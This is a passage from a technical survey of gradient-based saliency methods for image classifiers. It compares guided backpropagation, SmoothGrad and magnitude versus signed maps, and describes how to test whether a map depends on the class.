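A magnitude map drops the sign once, after the backward pass. DeconvNet (the deconvolutional network method) and guided backpropagation discard negative values at every ReLU during that pass. In the earlier example of three ReLUs, with forward inputs of 3, −1 and 2 and returning signals of 0.4, 0.9 and −0.5, the true gradient passed back 0.4, 0 and −0.5. DeconvNet would pass back 0.4, 0.9 and 0, and guided backpropagation would pass back 0.4, 0 and 0.

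Nie and colleagues analyzed the three rules in a small network with one convolutional layer, a ReLU and a final layer that produces the logits. All the weights are independent Gaussian random numbers with mean zero. The first theorem shows that the guided backpropagation map approaches the input image as the number of filters grows. A filter is active on an image patch only if its dot product with that patch is positive, so the active filters point, on average, in the direction of the patch. Guided backpropagation adds these filters together with nonnegative coefficients. With enough filters, their random differences average out and the sum approaches the patch.

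The class determines which active filters receive positive coefficients. But in a random network, any large random selection of active filters has nearly the same average, so the choice of class hardly affects the result. The proof assumes that all patches, treated as vectors, have about the same length. For filters of 3 by 3 pixels with three colours, Nie and colleagues estimate that at most about a thousand filters are needed to keep the error below 0.1.

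The second theorem covers the true gradient, whose coefficients are negative as often as positive. The contributions of the active filters therefore largely cancel, and the map is approximately Gaussian noise. DeconvNet also produces noise in this small network. Adding a max-pooling layer makes DeconvNet behave much like guided backpropagation, because pooling mostly selects positions where a filter was active. Another result extends the analysis to deeper random networks.

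The proof of the second theorem also shows that the variance of the gradient is nearly the same at every pixel, so such a random network has an almost flat envelope. Nie and colleagues expected training to bias the gradient towards particular pixels, and so to let it highlight the ones relevant to the class. But this bias may not depend on the class, since training could make ‖J_p‖ large at the same pixels for every class.

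Their argument for guided backpropagation in a trained VGG-16 is less rigorous. They compared the weights entering two neurons in the first fully connected layer and found very similar histograms. From this they inferred that the modified gradients of all neurons in that layer are almost the same map, so any positive mixture of them is that map too. Similar histograms are weak evidence for this, because two neurons can have the same set of weight values attached to different inputs. A separate experiment is better evidence. When they replaced the trained fully connected layers with random ones but kept the trained convolutional layers, the guided-backpropagation map barely changed.

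### Two papers that disagree

The evidence on the true gradient conflicts. Mahendran and Vedaldi treated each backward method as a reversed network with two inputs, a vector that selects the unit to explain and the information saved from the forward pass (the ReLU gates and the positions that max-pooling chose). In their experiment with the picture of a house, they changed only the selecting vector and kept the saved information fixed. The maps barely changed with the true gradient, DeconvNet, or a hybrid of the two that closely resembles guided backpropagation, although they did not measure the distances between maps.

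Mahendran and Vedaldi compare the saved information to the phase of a Fourier transform, which describes an image as a sum of waves. An image rebuilt from the correct phases and random wave strengths still has recognisable edges, because phase determines where the waves line up. Gates and pooling positions also record where features occurred but not how strong they were. The analogy fits DeconvNet and the hybrid best, since their extra ReLU keeps the returning signal positive, like the activations in the forward pass. The true gradient can also be negative, and its maps were fuzzier and lacked clear edges.

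Nie and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about the true gradient. They compared maps of a tabby cat by eye, and for each of 10,000 ImageNet images they also calculated the Euclidean distance between the maps for two randomly chosen logits. The average distance was much larger for the gradient than for guided backpropagation or DeconvNet, in both a random and a trained VGG-16.

They also slightly altered a picture of a panda so that the network classified it as "busby", a tall fur hat. The gradient map changed significantly, while the other two maps hardly changed. This is weaker evidence about classes, because altering the picture also changed which ReLUs were active. The gradient map might have changed even if it had been computed for the same logit both times.

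Later papers disagree about what Mahendran and Vedaldi found. Rebuffi and colleagues cite them for gradient maps that look indistinguishable across classes, while Nie and colleagues cite the same work among earlier observations that gradient maps are very sensitive to the class. The original text supports Rebuffi's reading, since Mahendran and Vedaldi write that choosing a different class unit does not select a different object.

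Mahendran and Vedaldi found near-identical maps while keeping the signs, so dropping the sign does not explain the disagreement. They printed their maps with an S-shaped brightness curve, which shows zero as mid-grey, negative values as darker and positive values as lighter. They took the largest absolute value across the colour channels only when they used the maps to outline objects. Nie and colleagues describe scaling their maps to between 0 and 1 and do not mention absolute values.

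The common envelope might partly explain why the maps look alike, though this is conjecture. On a mid-grey background, large derivatives of mixed sign appear as strong light and dark speckle, and small ones as nearly flat grey. Two classes with uncorrelated gradients could have speckle in the same places, and a viewer could reasonably call the maps the same without checking whether individual dots matched. Euclidean distance is computed dot by dot, so it would be large for the same pair.

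Mahendran and Vedaldi may have seen more than an envelope, because one of their selecting vectors was a random mixture of all units with no negative weights. Such a mixture averages out much of what is specific to each class, so if the classes have a sizeable shared component, the mixture's gradient should lean towards it. If the map for the mixture matched the map for the strongest unit in sign as well as location, the shared component would have to be large, but a comparison by eye cannot establish that.

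The Euclidean distances are also limited because they depend on how much each map varies as well as on how well two maps match. Two mostly flat maps with a few faint edges will be close even if the edges differ, while two noisy maps will be far apart unless their noise matches. The gap between the gradient and guided backpropagation may therefore partly reflect how noisy the gradient is. But the envelope cannot explain why Nie and colleagues also saw large differences by eye. Neither paper tests whether the differences in networks and pictures matter. Displaying the gradients of both networks for both pictures in the same way would separate the effect of display from the rest.

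### The case for absolute values

Smilkov and colleagues give a good reason for dropping the sign. If a network recognises balls of any colour, a dark ball on a bright background can have negative derivatives, because darkening it raises the "ball" logit, while a white ball on a dark background can have positive ones. The sign then depends on lighting and background, so a viewer who wants to locate the ball can ignore it. They found that absolute values gave clearer maps on ImageNet. Signs were more useful on MNIST, where the digits are always white and a positive derivative consistently indicates a positive signal for the class.

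Magnitudes also did better in tests of location. Rebuffi and colleagues used the pointing game to compare maps of the largest absolute derivative across channels with maps of the sum of the signed derivatives. They calculated both at various layers and used the best layer for each method. On the difficult photographs, the absolute version scored 66.4% against 57.9% with VGG-16, and 70.3% against 62.9% with ResNet-50. Part of the gain may come from taking a maximum instead of a sum, since strong derivatives of opposite sign can cancel when added. *Guided AbsoluteGrad* (2024) likewise argues for counting negative gradients by their size. Its method takes the absolute gradients of several modified copies of an image, weights them by how much the gradient varies between copies, and adds them up.

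Other researchers think dropping the sign loses too much information. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) leaves the magnitude map out of its comparison of methods because absolute values hide the difference between positive and negative evidence. The sign of a derivative isn't enough to tell the two apart, as the dark ball example shows, but it is necessary.

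Llorente and colleagues suggest making two maps for a class, one from the positive derivatives and one from the negative. They tested the positive maps by turning pixels black, starting with the most important, and recording how often the network kept its original prediction. A lower area under this curve means the prediction changed sooner. For a pretrained ResNet-18 on ten ImageNet classes, the area was 0.28 with the ordinary magnitude map and 0.21 with the positive map. For ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network, it fell from 0.49 to 0.37. The test favours the positive map by design, since blackening a pixel lowers its value, and doing so where the derivative is positive should reduce the score. The result confirms that the sign contains usable information about the prediction, but it doesn't show that positive maps locate objects better.

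The dark-ball argument is also much weaker when comparing two classes on one image. The ball is equally dark for both classes, so the background cannot explain why a pixel has a negative derivative for one class and a positive derivative for the other. These opposite signs mean that the same small change to the pixel raises one logit and lowers the other. Separate positive and negative maps preserve this difference, as in the dog-cat example, where the two negative maps have no pixels in common. Signed maps also preserve it if both classes use the same scale and the same neutral colour for zero.

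## Averaging over noise: what SmoothGrad changes between classes

SmoothGrad averages the input gradients of many noisy copies of an image. Derivatives that change sign from copy to copy largely cancel, while steady ones remain, so the map looks less grainy than a vanilla-gradient map. This can make the maps for two classes more or less alike, depending on which derivatives remain.

### The formula and its settings

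For class k and n noisy copies of the image x, the SmoothGrad map is

SG_k(x) = (1/n) Σ_i ∇f_k(x + ε_i), with ε_i ~ N(0, σ²I).

Each ε_i is a new set of Gaussian random numbers, one per pixel value, with mean zero and standard deviation σ. Every copy needs its own forward and backward pass, so a map from 50 copies takes roughly 50 times the computation of a vanilla-gradient map.

Smilkov and colleagues proposed SmoothGrad after observing that the derivatives were unstable. They moved an image in small steps towards a noisy version that a person could not distinguish from the original. The network classified every image along the way correctly, but the derivatives for one pixel's red, green and blue values changed significantly. They conjectured that these fluctuations cause the grain in vanilla-gradient maps, and that a local average would therefore be more meaningful than the gradient at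 any single point.

"SmoothGrad: removing noise by adding noise" sets σ, the standard deviation of the added noise, as a fraction of the range between the image's smallest and largest pixel values. On Inception v3, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, noise of 10–20% gave the best balance between sharpening the map and keeping the structure of the image. For pixel values from 0 to 255, that is a σ of about 25 to 51. The best level varied between images. Averaging more than 50 noisy copies made little further difference, which is plausible because averaging 50 independent fluctuations already reduces their typical size to about 14% of the original.

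They judged these settings by eye. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, question whether saliency maps should be smooth at all. They randomly reassigned the labels on photographs of pairs of bird species, then added an artifact, such as a watermark, to the images of one class, so that only the artifact could predict the label. Even when classifiers trained on these images exceeded 95% accuracy, none of the five methods tested, including SmoothGrad and the vanilla gradient, consistently placed nearly all of its attribution on the altered region. The test measures where attribution falls, not how it differs between classes, but it gives a reason not to assume that a cleaner map is more accurate.

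### All classes still share a Jacobian

At the noisy copy x + ε_i, the network has a Jacobian J_i, and the input gradient of class k is J_iᵀw_k. The class weights w_k are the same for every copy, so they come out of the sum:

SG_k(x) = J̄ᵀw_k, with J̄ = (1/n) Σ_i J_i.

The average Jacobian J̄ can differ a lot from the Jacobian of the clean image, but it doesn't depend on the class. It is exactly the same for two classes if both maps use the same noisy copies. If the software draws new noise for each class, the two averages differ by a random error that shrinks as n grows.

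The shared component becomes J̄ᵀw̄, where w̄ is the average of the class weight vectors. Averaging over noise reduces the parts of this component that fluctuate and keeps the steady parts, as it does for the rest of the gradient. SmoothGrad does not subtract what the classes have in common.

*Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues, 2021) proves that SmoothGrad is linear, meaning that the map for a sum of two functions is the sum of their maps. Adding the same function to every logit therefore adds the same pattern to every class's SmoothGrad map, no matter how many noisy copies of the input are averaged.

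Averaging can still change the size of the shared component relative to the rest. In the four-pixel dog-cat example, the dog and cat features have slopes of 1, the fur feature has a slope of 3, and the cosine between the two gradients is 0.36. If noise disrupts the fur texture so that the average fur slope falls to 1 while the other two stay the same, the cosine falls to −0.5. If instead the dog and cat slopes fall to 0.5 and the fur slope stays at 3, the cosine rises to 0.78.

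### What the average converges to

As the number of copies grows, SmoothGrad approaches the gradient of a smoothed logit:

SG_k(x) → ∇f̃_k(x), with f̃_k(x) = E[f_k(x + ε)].

The smoothed logit f̃_k is the average score over noisy versions of the image. This average is a convolution with a Gaussian, and *AdaptGrad* (2024) treats SmoothGrad as a random-sampling estimate of a convolution. Because f_k is a weighted sum of features, f̃_k is a sum of the smoothed features, E[h(x + ε)], with the same weights. All classes use the same smoothed features.

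Agarwal and colleagues derive another formula for this limit. The value at pixel p is

cov(x_p + ε_p, f_k(x + ε)) / σ²,

the covariance between the noisy pixel value and the logit, divided by the noise variance. In principle, a user could estimate the map without backpropagation, by adding noise many times and recording how each logit varies with each pixel value. If brightening a pixel tends to raise the "boxer" and "tiger cat" logits equally, it has the same value in both maps, although it does nothing to favour one answer over the other.

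They also prove that as the image changes, the limiting map changes at a rate bounded in proportion to the largest gradient divided by σ. This guarantees some stability between similar images, but it doesn't limit how alike the maps for two classes can be.

Seo, Choe and colleagues (2018), in *Noise-adding Methods of Saliency Map as Series of Higher Order Partial Derivative*, dispute that SmoothGrad smooths the gradient. They expand the average as a Taylor series, which begins

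SG_k(x) ≈ ∇f_k(x) + (σ²/2) Δ∇f_k(x) + …,

where Δ adds up the second derivatives with respect to all the pixel values. From this they conclude that SmoothGrad adds higher-order derivatives to the gradient instead of smoothing it. But the added terms are the smoothing, written as a series. If a derivative varies as cos(ωt) along some direction in the space of images, Gaussian averaging multiplies it by exp(−σ²ω²/2). The series gives 1 − σ²ω²/2 + …, which is the expansion of the same factor.

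The series is also hard to apply to the logits of a ReLU network, which is piecewise linear. Its higher derivatives are zero almost everywhere, so the series would imply that averaging has no effect. In practice, noise moves the image across the boundaries between linear pieces, where the gates change. Seo and colleagues assume a smooth score that has passed through a function such as softmax, and cite proofs that neural networks can approximate any smooth function to support this assumption.

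*On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* (2025) describes the gradient and the Gaussian noise as acting together like a band-pass filter, which passes mainly a middle range of frequencies. Frequency here means how rapidly the score varies as the image changes, not how fine the image's detail is. Differentiation multiplies a component of frequency ω by ω, and averaging multiplies it by exp(−σ²ω²/2), where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. The product is largest at ω = 1/σ, so doubling σ halves the frequency at which the filter peaks.

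The filter is the same for every class. If the evidence that distinguishes two classes makes the logits vary faster than the evidence they share, a larger σ will suppress the distinguishing evidence more, so σ can affect how similar the two maps look. The same paper warns of the temptation to choose settings that produce the expected explanation, so a fair comparison should fix one σ for both classes in advance.

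### Two constructed cases

Suppose that the gradients of two classes consist of stable parts, which would survive any amount of averaging, and fluctuations:

g₁ = s + d + e₁ and g₂ = s − d + e₂.

Here s is the shared component, the average of the two stable gradients. The class-specific part d is half their difference, so it enters the two gradients with opposite signs. Any two gradients can be split this way. The fluctuations e₁ and e₂ change from one noisy copy of the input to the next.

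Let the mean square per pixel be 1 for s, c for d, and 10 for each fluctuation. Assume that s and d are uncorrelated across pixels, and that the fluctuations are independent between classes and between copies. Averaging n copies divides the mean square of the fluctuations by n, so the cosine between the signed maps is approximately

(1 − c) / (1 + c + 10/n).

Here, n = 1 represents the vanilla gradient, treated as a single noisy draw. The table also gives the cosine between the magnitude maps, which are formed by taking absolute values after averaging. This calculation also assumes that the values across pixels are Gaussian.

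| Mean square of class-specific part, c | Copies | Cosine of signed maps | Cosine of magnitude maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.07 | 0.64 |
| 0.25 | 50 | 0.52 | 0.72 |
| 2.25 | 1 | −0.09 | 0.64 |
| 2.25 | 50 | −0.36 | 0.68 |

With a single copy, the signed maps look almost unrelated for either value of c, because the fluctuations are larger than the stable parts. Averaging reduces the fluctuations, so the maps become more alike when c is 0.25, where the shared component is larger, and more opposed when c is 2.25, where the class-specific component is larger. Even with unlimited copies, the cosines would only reach 0.60 and −0.38, respectively, because the remaining differences are stable.

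The magnitude maps become more alike in both cases, because taking absolute values removes the sign. If two SmoothGrad magnitude maps match better than the vanilla ones, a user can't tell from this whether the two class scores respond to the pixels in the same direction or in opposite directions.

Rebuffi and colleagues found a negative correlation between gradient maps for the most and least likely classes, which may be a case where the class-specific part dominates. If the negative correlation is stable under noise, SmoothGrad should strengthen it.

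The assumption that the two classes' gradients fluctuate independently is doubtful. When noise flips some gates, the same jump in the Jacobian changes both gradients. These changes are uncorrelated on average if the class weights are unrelated random vectors, but two dog breeds probably have many similar weights. Drawing separate noise for each class makes the sampling errors independent, but it doesn't help with the vanilla maps, which come from the same image and gates.

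If the fluctuations are correlated between the classes with coefficient r, the numerator of the cosine becomes 1 − c + 10r/n. With c at 0.25 and r at 0.9, averaging 50 copies lowers the cosine from 0.87 to 0.64, although the shared component is still the larger stable part. The vanilla maps were alike mainly because their fluctuations were similar, and averaging removed most of those fluctuations. With c at 2.25 and r at 0.5, averaging changes the cosine from 0.28 to −0.33, so maps that had looked somewhat similar now look somewhat opposed.

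The copies may not be independent of each other either. With very little noise, most gates stay the same, so the copies have similar fluctuations. If averaging 50 copies reduced the fluctuations only as much as averaging five independent ones, the cosines would be 0.23 and −0.24 instead of 0.52 and −0.36. Stronger noise makes the copies more independent but can also change the stable parts by destroying features that the network relied on in the clean image.

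### Absolute values before the average

The fluctuations cancel only if the derivatives keep their signs until after averaging. Some descriptions of SmoothGrad allow or require taking absolute values first. Adebayo and colleagues define it as the average of any chosen explanation over noisy copies of the input, and that explanation could be a magnitude map. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) puts the absolute value inside the average. It also describes SmoothGrad as an estimate of a smoothed model's gradient, which is true of the signed average but not of the formula it gives.

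Two related methods also prevent cancellation. SmoothGrad-Squared averages the squares of the derivatives, and VarGrad takes their variance across the copies. Consider one pixel whose derivative alternates between 3 and −3, and another whose derivative is always 1:

| Calculation | Alternating pixel | Steady pixel |
|---|---|---|
| Average, then absolute value | 0 | 1 |
| Absolute value, then average | 3 | 1 |
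| SmoothGrad-Squared | 9 | 1 |
| VarGrad | 9 | 0 |

Only the calculation in the top row makes the steady pixel brighter than the alternating one. The last two rows are related because the average of the squares equals the square of the average plus the variance, so SmoothGrad-Squared is the square of the signed SmoothGrad map plus VarGrad. In the constructed case with c at 0.25 and 50 copies, the mean value of SmoothGrad-Squared is 11.25. The squared signed map contributes 1.45 of this and the variance contributes 9.8, or 87%.

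This makes it much easier to see the common envelope, the tendency of all classes to have large derivatives in the same places. In the earlier example, where the derivatives have a variance of 1 in half of the image and 9 in the other half, the squared maps of two classes have a correlation of 0.16. If the derivatives also fluctuate independently from copy to copy, averaging the squares over 50 copies raises the correlation to 16/(16 + 82/50) ≈ 0.91, without blurring across pixels. Averaging the signed derivatives before squaring leaves the correlation at 0.16.

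VarGrad removes both the shared and the class-specific parts of the stable gradient. Seo and colleagues show that VarGrad contains no term for the gradient itself and depends only on higher-order derivatives. In terms of the Jacobian J, its value at pixel p for class k is w_kᵀC_pw_k, where C_p is the covariance matrix of the pixel's column of J across the noisy copies. C_p is the same for all classes. If the class weights are random, with independent entries of equal variance, the expected value is proportional to the sum of the diagonal of C_p, which is also the same for every class. VarGrad maps for two classes can therefore look alike because the network's features are unstable at the same pixels.

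### The original test of discriminativity

Smilkov and colleagues based their judgement that SmoothGrad separates two objects best on difference maps, which they calculated as

scale(∂y₁/∂x) − scale(∂y₂/∂x),

where y₁ and y₂ are the logits of the two classes and "scale" stretches each map to run from 0 to 1. For SmoothGrad, the averaged gradients take the place of the plain ones. Red marked pixels with a higher value in the map for y₁, blue marked pixels with a higher value in the map for y₂, and grey marked pixels with equal values.

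The SmoothGrad paper compared SmoothGrad with the vanilla gradient, guided backpropagation and integrated gradients, a method that averages gradients along a path from a reference image to the real one. Its claim was explicitly qualitative and rested on the images it displayed. The paper also describes an inspection of 200 randomly sampled images, but that inspection was for visual coherence, meaning whether the highlights fell on the object rather than the background.

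A difference map of this kind can be clear even if the two original maps are very similar. In the constructed case with c at 0.25, subtracting one signed gradient from the other removes s and leaves 2d plus fluctuations. For a single copy, the class-specific part of the difference has a mean square of 1 and the fluctuations have a mean square of 20. Averaging 50 copies reduces the fluctuations to 0.4, which makes the class-specific pattern easy to see. The same averaging raises the cosine between the two maps from 0.07 to 0.52, so SmoothGrad can improve the difference map while making the separate heatmaps more alike.

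The result also depends on the scaling, and the paper does not specify whether absolute values are taken before it. For the dog-cat example, the difference is (0.75, −0.75, 0, 0) if the derivatives keep their signs and (0.33, −0.33, 0, 0) if they don't. Either way, the difference is zero at the fur pixel, which is the brightest in both maps.

Scaling can also create a difference where none existed. Suppose two magnitude maps both have a minimum of 0 and a value of 3 at the same pixel, but the maximum is 6 in the first map and 3 in the second. After scaling, the pixel is 0.5 in the first map and 1 in the second, so it appears strongly coloured in the difference map even though both classes have the same derivative there.

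### Later measurements

Direct measurements of SmoothGrad's class sensitivity are hard to find, and some comparisons of class sensitivity leave it out. For example, *Quantitative Evaluations on Saliency Methods* (Li, Bai and colleagues, 2020) covers the vanilla gradient, Grad-CAM and several other methods, but not SmoothGrad.

In *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks*, Satkiewicz, Corizzo and Pietroń (2025) used ResNet-50 and 1,000 ImageNet images to measure how similar the maps are between classes. For each image, they correlated the map for the true class with the map for another class chosen at random, keeping the signs and all three colour channels. They reported only the absolute values of the mean correlations, which were 0.032 for the vanilla gradient (standard deviation 0.23) and 0.024 for SmoothGrad (standard deviation 0.20).

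These numbers are strong evidence that signed gradient maps are usually not near-identical across classes, at least in this network. They are weaker evidence about any one pair, because positive and negative correlations cancel in the mean. The standard deviations imply that correlations of around 0.2 or −0.2 were common. Magnitude maps of the same gradients could be much more alike.

SmoothGrad made the maps steadier without much changing the average relationship between maps for different classes. When Satkiewicz and colleagues slightly perturbed the image, the largest change in the map, relative to the map's own size, averaged 0.95 for the vanilla gradient and 0.64 for SmoothGrad. The spread of the class correlations narrowed slightly. If averaging had exposed strong stable parts that were alike in some pairs of classes and opposed in others, we would expect a wider spread, based on the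 constructed cases.

The paper's own method, SoftPullback, did produce a wider spread of correlations between classes. In the backward pass, it replaces the ReLU's all-or-nothing gates with intermediate values to approximate averaging the gates over nearby images, and it softens max-pooling in a similar way. The mean class correlation was still only 0.062, but the standard deviation was 0.42, so pairs of maps were often clearly alike or clearly opposed. This result fits the prediction, but the evidence is indirect because softening the gates is not the same calculation as averaging true gradients.

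*Finding the right XAI method* (2023) tested explanations of a fully connected network that predicted the decade from a map of surface temperatures. The test compared explanations for the predicted decade with explanations for the others. Over 50 samples, SmoothGrad separated the classes slightly better than the plain gradient, and a related method that also adds noise to the network's weights gave a larger improvement. All the methods scored fairly low on this test. The paper attributes this to the continuous trend in temperatures, which gives neighbouring decades many features in common.

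## Testing whether a map depends on the class

Similar maps for two classes on one photograph are weak evidence about a saliency method, because the similarity could come from the photograph, the two classes or the colour scale. A test of class sensitivity changes only the class, measures how similar the two maps are, and repeats the comparison on many images.

### The procedure

1. Fix the network, the image size and the method's settings. For SmoothGrad, this includes σ, the number of noisy copies and the random seed, so that both classes get the same noise.
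2. Choose a rule for picking the two classes before looking at any maps.
3. Backpropagate from each class's logit and save the raw derivatives.
4. Make a signed map and a magnitude map for each class from these derivatives.
5. Compare the two signed maps with each other, then the two magnitude maps, using at least one numerical measure.
6. Repeat on a few hundred images or more, and report the distribution of scores as well as the average.

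The test needs logits because softmax ties the probabilities of different classes together. Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand, in *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps* (2023), give the gradient of a probability as

∇P_i = P_i (∇f_i − Σ_j P_j ∇f_j).

If the probabilities of "boxer" and "tiger cat" sum to 1, the gradient of the boxer probability is P_boxer P_cat (∇f_boxer − ∇f_cat), and the gradient of the cat probability is its negative. The signed maps then have a correlation of −1 and the magnitude maps are identical, regardless of what the network has learned about dogs and cats.

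Spearman's rank correlation is a good default measure. It replaces each pixel's value with its rank within the map and correlates the ranks. Rescaling a map to run from 0 to 1 leaves the ranks unchanged, and a few extreme pixels cannot dominate the result. In the four-pixel dog-cat example, the rank correlation is 0.2 for the signed maps and 0.8 for the magnitude maps.

SSIM compares brightness, contrast and pattern in small windows and averages the results. It is closer to what a viewer notices, but it depends on how the software scaled the maps. It is also close to 1 wherever both maps are nearly flat, so two mostly dark maps can score highly even if their bright details differ.

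A third option is to count how many of the brightest pixels the two maps share. The top 5% of a 224-by-224 map is about 2,500 pixels, and two unrelated maps would share about 125 of these by chance. This measure suits magnitude maps, where viewers look at the brightest areas, but it ignores all pixels below the cut-off.

Whether two maps count as similar can depend on the measure. When Adebayo and colleagues randomised the top layers of Inception v3, maps of the gradient multiplied by the image still looked much like the originals. SSIM and the rank correlation of absolute values both reflected this similarity, but the rank correlation of signed values dropped to zero almost as soon as the randomisation began. Blurring can also affect the comparison because it brings out the common envelope, so magnitude maps are worth comparing both at full resolution and after a slight blur.

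An average can hide wide variation between pairs of maps. For vanilla gradients on ResNet-50, Satkiewicz and colleagues found a mean correlation near zero (magnitude 0.032), with a standard deviation of 0.23. Over 1,000 images, the standard error of that mean is about 0.007, so the average is precise. But if the correlations follow a bell curve, about one pair in five has a correlation above 0.3 or below −0.3. These calculations count each image as one independent observation, because neighbouring pixels or several class pairs from the same photograph add less evidence than new photographs.

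### Which two classes to compare

The most direct test for the boxer and tiger-cat problem is to compare the maps for two objects in the same picture. If the objects stand apart and the network recognises each from its own features, their magnitude maps should be bright in different places. Sixt and colleagues suggest that class insensitivity went unnoticed partly because MNIST, CIFAR and ImageNet images contain only one class of object. When a picture contains only a dog, a map that highlights the dog looks right for any dog-related label, even if the map doesn't depend on the class.

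Comparing maps for the two most likely classes tests whether the maps help explain a close decision, which is often what a user cares about. But the result is hard to interpret because these classes are frequently similar, such as two terrier breeds. A high correlation between the maps could mean that the method ignores the class or that the network relies on the same muzzle and coat for both.

Comparing the maps for the most and least likely classes makes shared evidence a poor explanation for any similarity, because the least likely class is almost never in the image and seldom resembles the most likely one. However, few users would ever want to see the map for the least likely class. A method could also pass this test and still produce maps that fail to distinguish a boxer from a bulldog.

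Choosing the classes with the highest and lowest scores can also lower the signed correlation. In a ReLU network without bias terms, a logit equals the dot product of its gradient with the image, f_k(x) = ∇f_k · x. If the likeliest class has a logit of 20 and the least likely has −10, their gradients have components of opposite sign along x, which add 20 × (−10)/‖x‖² to the dot product of the two gradients. The effect on the correlation depends on how much of each gradient lies along x, and bias terms weaken the relationship between logit and gradient.

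The random-logit test of Sixt and colleagues compares the map for the true class with the map for a class drawn at random. Drawing the class at random involves less selection on the scores, and a random ImageNet class is usually unrelated to the picture, although for a photograph of a dog it will sometimes be another breed. The modified backward rules that collapse to a single direction had SSIM scores very close to 1, while the other methods scored 0.4 to 0.8. Scores in that lower range are harder to interpret as visible similarity, because flat areas can raise SSIM. Quantus, a software library for evaluating explanations, includes a version of the random-logit test.

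### Results for the likeliest and least likely classes

Rebuffi and colleagues ran this comparison on VGG-16 with one validation image from each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. They enlarged every map to 224 by 224 pixels and computed Spearman correlations for maps taken at several layers. Guided backpropagation and excitation backpropagation, which passes back only positive contributions, scored close to 1 at every layer. The contrastive version of excitation backpropagation, which subtracts a map for "not this class", scored closest to zero. The signed sum of the gradient across channels, Grad-CAM, and linear approximation had negative scores. Linear approximation multiplies the gradient by the layer's activations and adds up the channels.

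All three methods with negative scores add the channels together with their signs. Rebuffi and colleagues describe this sum as a vote, in which channels that support one class can count against the other. This explanation does not apply to the usual vanilla-gradient map, which keeps the largest absolute derivative across channels. When the cat's weight on fur is −1 in the four-pixel example, the signed maps have a rank correlation of −1, but the magnitude maps have a rank correlation of 0.8. The signed sum can therefore have a negative score even when the magnitude maps look nearly the same.

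One of their illustrations shows a similar reversal in a real network. The image's true label was "fence", the network's top answer was "Cardigan Welsh corgi", and the least likely class was "black widow spider". Linear approximation gave strongly negatively correlated maps for the corgi and the spider, while a method called selective NormGrad gave strongly positively correlated maps. Both methods start by multiplying the gradient by the activations, but selective NormGrad then discards the negative products and takes the length of what remains. For the same image and classes, the conclusion about class sensitivity therefore depended on the final step of making the map.

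Li and colleagues applied the same kind of test to two datasets of everyday photographs, COCO 2017 and PASCAL VOC 2012, using ResNet-50 and VGG-16. They computed Pearson correlations and averaged them over both datasets and both networks.

| Method | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Guided backpropagation | 0.99 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.516 |
| Vanilla gradient | 0.461 |
| Contrastive excitation backpropagation | 0.226 |
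| Grad-CAM | 0.013 |
| Occlusion | −0.099 |
| RISE | −0.239 |

Occlusion and RISE hide parts of the image and record how the class score changes, without using gradients. For one COCO image, guided backpropagation produced almost identical maps for "cat", the most likely class, and "bed", the least likely, but the occlusion and RISE maps for the two classes highlighted complementary regions.

The vanilla gradient's correlation of 0.461 looks inconsistent with the negative scores that Rebuffi and colleagues found for signed sums, and with the near-zero mean on ResNet-50. Dropping the sign could account for much of the difference. Li and colleagues' formula for the gradient map contains no absolute value, but it also omits the step that merges the three colour channels into one, which is usually done by taking the largest absolute derivative. If they merged the channels this way, the common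 envelope would produce a moderate positive correlation. The baseline that raises cosines of magnitude maps cannot be the cause, because it does not affect correlations. The studies also differ in their photographs, networks and correlation measures, so this explanation is plausible but unconfirmed.

Even at face value, 0.461 is far from 0.99. Maps with this value have much in common but also differ substantially, so a viewer might call them "the same" or "different" depending on the blur and the colour scale.

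### Whether zero is the best score

Researchers disagree about how correlated a good method's maps for the most and least likely classes should be. Rebuffi and colleagues want a correlation near zero. They reason that the least likely class is absent from the image, so its map should contain no useful information and be unrelated to the other map. Li and colleagues accept a correlation of zero or below, and stress that a low correlation is necessary for a good method but not sufficient.

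Whether the correlation should be zero depends on what the map is supposed to show. If it shows where an object is, the map for an absent spider should be blank. If it shows how pixels affect the score, the map may well need negative values on the corgi's face, because the face may lower the spider's logit. A negative correlation would then be correct for a faithful signed map.

Signed maps with a strongly negative score still look similar when shown as magnitude maps. At −1, the second signed map is the first with its colours reversed, so it adds almost no spatial information, and their magnitude maps are the same up to scale. The procedure therefore scores signed and magnitude maps separately. A signed score of −0.8 with a magnitude score of 0.8 indicates that the two classes respond to the same places in opposite ways. Scores near zero on both suggest that the classes depend on different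 places, or that the maps are mostly noise.

Two maps can have a correlation near zero simply because one of them is noise. Rebuffi and colleagues proposed meta-saliency, a technique that takes one small training step towards the chosen class before computing the map. It brought the correlations closer to zero for nearly all the methods they tried. They expected this because the step should make the map for an absent class uninformative, and in their example the spider's map did look more random afterwards. The lower correlation came from degrading one of the maps, so the map for the most likely class may not have become any more specific.

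Satkiewicz and colleagues compared 11 methods on ResNet-50 by the mean correlation between their maps for different classes. Gradient ascent, which changes the image in several small steps to raise one class's logit and displays the total change as the map, had the lowest correlation, 0.002. Yet its maps usually looked like noise, and small perturbations of the image changed them, on average, by more than the maps' own magnitude. PullbackAscent, their version of the same procedure with softened ReLU gates and pooling, had the highest correlation, 0.212, but its maps showed recognisable features of the chosen class, such as an ostrich's neck and beak in photographs with no ostrich.

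They suggest that a higher score can partly reflect visual structure that the classes share, since their method reuses shapes already in the image for whichever class it targets. This reading defends their own method, but the pictures support it. They report the random-logit score as a sanity check and leave it out of their ranking of methods.

A user can separate noise from class sensitivity by measuring how well a map agrees with itself. For SmoothGrad, this means making two maps for "boxer" with different noise, doing the same for "tiger cat", and dividing the correlation between classes by the typical correlation within a class:

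r_corrected = r_between / √(r_boxer × r_cat).

In the constructed SmoothGrad case from the previous section, with a class-specific mean square of 0.25 and 50 copies, the cosine between classes was 0.52. Two maps of the same class with fresh noise would have a cosine of 0.86. Dividing the first cosine by the second gives 0.60, which is what the cosine between classes would be with unlimited copies. With a single copy, the cosines are 0.07 and 0.11, and their ratio is again about 0.60, so dividing by the cosine within a class gives the same result even when the maps are much noisier.

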